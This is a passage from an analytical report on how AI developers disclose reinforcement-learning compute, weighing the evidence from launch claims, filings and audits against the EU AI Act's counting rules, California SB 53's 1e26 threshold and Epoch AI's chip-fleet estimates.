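An executive's remark at a launch is the hardest kind of statement to check. The speaker may be improvising and often leaves the baseline unstated, as Musk did with his factor of 100. Sworn testimony is more credible because a witness who knowingly lies can face prosecution. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. But that figure is planned spending for the whole company and does not show how much would go to RL.

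A launch slide is slightly better than a remark because readers can measure its proportions and compare them with other claims, though they have to assume the designer drew it to scale. Blog text is better still, since the company chose the words in advance and readers can examine each one. For example, the heading above OpenAI's sentence about o3 is part of the evidence that "training compute" meant RL.

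A technical report can include enough numbers for readers to check them against each other and against outside estimates, as DeepSeek's report on R1 did. But the developer decides what to include, and usually faces no specific penalty for getting a compute figure wrong.

Materially false statements in a stock market filing can lead to investor lawsuits and regulatory penalties. Denain and Wu call these filings their best source so far on compute spending. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed research and development compute costs of $141 million and $216 million, respectively, before they listed in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu still had to estimate how much of this went to final training runs. Z.ai's figure covers only fees to outside suppliers, not the cost of its own hardware.

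Filings are precise about what investors need to know, mostly money and contracts. Willison (2026) quotes a passage in which SpaceX identifies the site where it was training Grok 5 and gives the terms of its contract with Anthropic. The glossary in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of the filing, defines "AI compute" as infrastructure, including processors, networking, storage and power systems. Under that definition, "ten times more compute" would describe the equipment the company has, regardless of how much computation that equipment performs.

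An outside audit would provide the best evidence. An auditor with access to a developer's records could compare the log of each training job with the bills for chips and power, and see which runs the developer left out. No auditor has published such a check for o1, o3 or Grok 4.

California has begun to set up outside checks on AI safety, though not on compute figures. In September 2026, its governor signed a law that sets up a framework for independent organizations to assess AI models and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would make independent testing mandatory throughout training, development and deployment, but they are not yet law.

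### The minimum that would settle the disputes

Seven items would resolve most of the disagreements over the three disclosures:

1. The scope: RL alone, the whole final run, or experiments too.
2. The unit, GPU-hours or FLOP.
3. The type of chip and the hours it ran. These give the approximate cost and an upper limit on the arithmetic.
4. The number format, such as 8-bit or 16-bit.
5. The number of tokens the model generated, and how many of them it learned from. Together with the number of parameters used per token, this gives an estimate in FLOP that doesn't depend on utilization.
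6. The baseline, by name, for every multiplier.
7. The treatment of discarded runs, including failed attempts and restarts.

The table shows how much of this OpenAI and xAI supplied.

| Item | o1 chart | o3 claim and chart | Grok 4 chart and launch page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | RL, judging by the text above the chart | "Training compute", under a heading about RL | Separate bars for RL and pretraining |
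| Unit | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Chip type and hours | Missing | Missing | 200,000 GPUs, without type or hours |
| Number format | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Tokens generated | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Baseline | An undisclosed starting amount | Probably o1, judging by the chart | Pretraining for the bars, unnamed for the "order of magnitude" |
| Discarded runs | Missing | Missing | Missing |

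A statement is checkable when some of these items overlap, because readers can then compare them. Suppose a developer reports that a model with 100 billion parameters per token generated 10 trillion tokens in RL and learned from 4 trillion of them. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token generated and 6 for each token learned from, the run took 4.4e24 FLOP. If the developer also reports 20 million H100-hours of 16-bit arithmetic, the chips could have performed at most 7.1e25 FLOP, so they ran at about 6 percent utilization, which is plausible for RL. With 1 million hours instead, utilization would be 124 percent, so at least one of the reported numbers would have to be wrong.

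A developer could supply several of these items without revealing its costs. It could state the scope, unit and baseline in a few words. For example, xAI could have written that Grok 4's RL used as many GPU-hours as its pretraining and a stated fraction of pretraining's FLOP. Rivals would have learned something about xAI's efficiency but nothing about its budget. Absolute chip-hours and token counts are more sensitive, so a developer may reasonably want to show them only to a regulator.

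### How the EU counts RL

The European Union already asks for such a figure in confidence. Its AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, with further duties for models that may pose "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk once a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 1e25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex on how to calculate cumulative training compute.

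As a general rule, the European Commission (2025) tells providers to include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This covers compute that directly updates the parameters, in both pretraining and RL. Providers must also include the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, even if they discard most of it. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. The attempts a model generates during RL fit the description of such synthetic data, including those it never learns from.

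The annex also answers several of the questions that OpenAI left open about o3:

| Compute | Does it count toward the EU total? |
|---|---|
| An earlier model's training, if the new model starts from its parameters | Yes |
| Writing private training examples with an earlier model | Yes |
| That earlier model's own training, if it only wrote the examples | No |
| Training a separate model to grade answers | No |
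| Evaluations and safety tests | No |
| Failed data experiments and exploratory research | No |

The annex is less clear about whether to count the compute used to run a grading model during RL. It excludes the compute used to train the grader, but the general rule seems to include the compute used to run it, because the grades help improve the main model.

Providers can calculate the total by using the usual conversion from GPU-hours to FLOP or by counting operations from the model's design. For ordinary language models, the Commission approximates the second count as 6 × parameters × training tokens. This works for pretraining but would undercount RL because it leaves out generation. If a developer discards 60 percent of equally long attempts, as Chen and colleagues did in their coding experiment, generation adds 5 FLOP per parameter for every 6 used for learning. The approximation would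 then leave out 45 percent of the operations in the RL stage.

The Commission accepts estimates that are, in the provider's best judgment, accurate to within 30 percent, and expects the provider to document its assumptions. It counts every operation equally, whatever the number format. A provider following these rules would therefore have to settle nearly all seven items on the list.

The public doesn't see the result. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notification includes the compute estimate and the method behind it, according to *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, on the marketing news site PPC Land. The Commission must keep confidential business information secret. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual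 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Even the Commission may have to wait for figures on the three models discussed here. OpenAI and xAI launched all three before 2 August 2025, and providers of models on the EU market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### California's threshold

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in 2026 (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). It applies to frontier models, which it defines as broadly capable models trained with more than 1e26 operations. That total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, RL or other material modifications (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws). It counts both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by switching number formats. The definition doesn't specify whether discarded attempts or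 failed runs count.

RL can decide whether the law covers a model. Take a hypothetical model with 8e25 FLOP of pretraining, whose RL took exactly as much time on the same chips. If both stages ran at the same utilization, the total is:

8e25 + 8e25 = 1.6e26 FLOP

The model is well over the threshold. If RL ran at a fifth of pretraining's utilization, the total is:

8e25 + 1.6e25 = 9.6e25 FLOP

In the second case, the law doesn't cover the model, although the developer used the same chips for the same number of hours. Coverage changes when RL's utilization is a quarter of pretraining's, which is well within the range that analysts consider plausible. The total in the second case is only 4 percent below the threshold. The EU's 30 percent margin would easily allow an error that small, but here it could change which rules apply. A chart with two equal bars would look the same in both cases.

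The law doesn't require developers to publish compute figures. For each new frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments. The law bans materially false or misleading statements only about catastrophic risk, its management and compliance with the developer's own safety framework, so the ban normally wouldn't cover an inflated RL multiplier in a launch video.

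An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opposition, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The final law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the compute-based definition of a frontier model. The department must consider whether people other than the developer can verify which models qualify.

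Outside databases can't yet supply the information missing from developers' statements. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027, but it counts a base model and its RL-trained versions as one. It would therefore be a poor guide to models that pass the threshold only because of RL.

### What chip counts and power can reveal

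Chips, buildings and power supplies are harder to hide than training logs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use. It gives each total in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same combined peak speed.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
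| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's own figures for its data centers' power capacity, which grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts a year later. Epoch AI converted these into chip counts using the power needs of Nvidia hardware and assumptions about which generations OpenAI had. The 2025 result is about 1,100 watts per H100-equivalent.

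Spending provides a separate check on estimates of OpenAI's chip count. Media reports put the company's cloud bill for 2025 at $16 billion. At $2 per H100-hour, that would pay for about 910,000 chips running all year, which falls between Epoch AI's estimates of 386,000 at the start of the year and 1.74 million at the end.

Fleet totals can rule out extreme claims, such as a claim that o3's RL used 1e27 FLOP. At 10 percent utilization, that much compute would have taken OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2024 about ten months, longer than the seven months between the o1 chart and o3's release. But at the same utilization, the fleet could have performed 1e25 FLOP in three days and 1e24 in about seven hours, so the totals can't narrow down the range that matters for o3.

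The number of GPUs alone is a weaker check, because chips differ. Saleem reports in *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its 'Mish-Mash' Of GPUs* that Colossus 1 had over 220,000 GPUs in May 2026, a mixture of H100s, H200s and the much faster GB200s. Epoch AI counts the site as about 300,000 H100-equivalents. A site's size also doesn't show whose model is running there. For example, SpaceX has rented all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic.

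The larger problem is that a fleet total combines research, training and serving customers. It gives the number of chips and their peak speed, but not how long they worked on RL or at what utilization, which are also needed to calculate FLOP.

RL for released models may have used only a small share of OpenAI's compute in 2025, though the share can be estimated only roughly. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the company's compute went to research and development. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took 10 to 23 percent of R&D compute across OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If that range applied to OpenAI in 2025, and RL took between a tenth and two thirds of those runs, RL for released models would have used 0.5 to 7.5 percent of the fleet, or about 9,000 to 130,000 H100-equivalents. The uncertainty in the fleet estimate spans more than 900,000 H100-equivalents, so OpenAI could have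 increased this RL tenfold without a visible change in the total.
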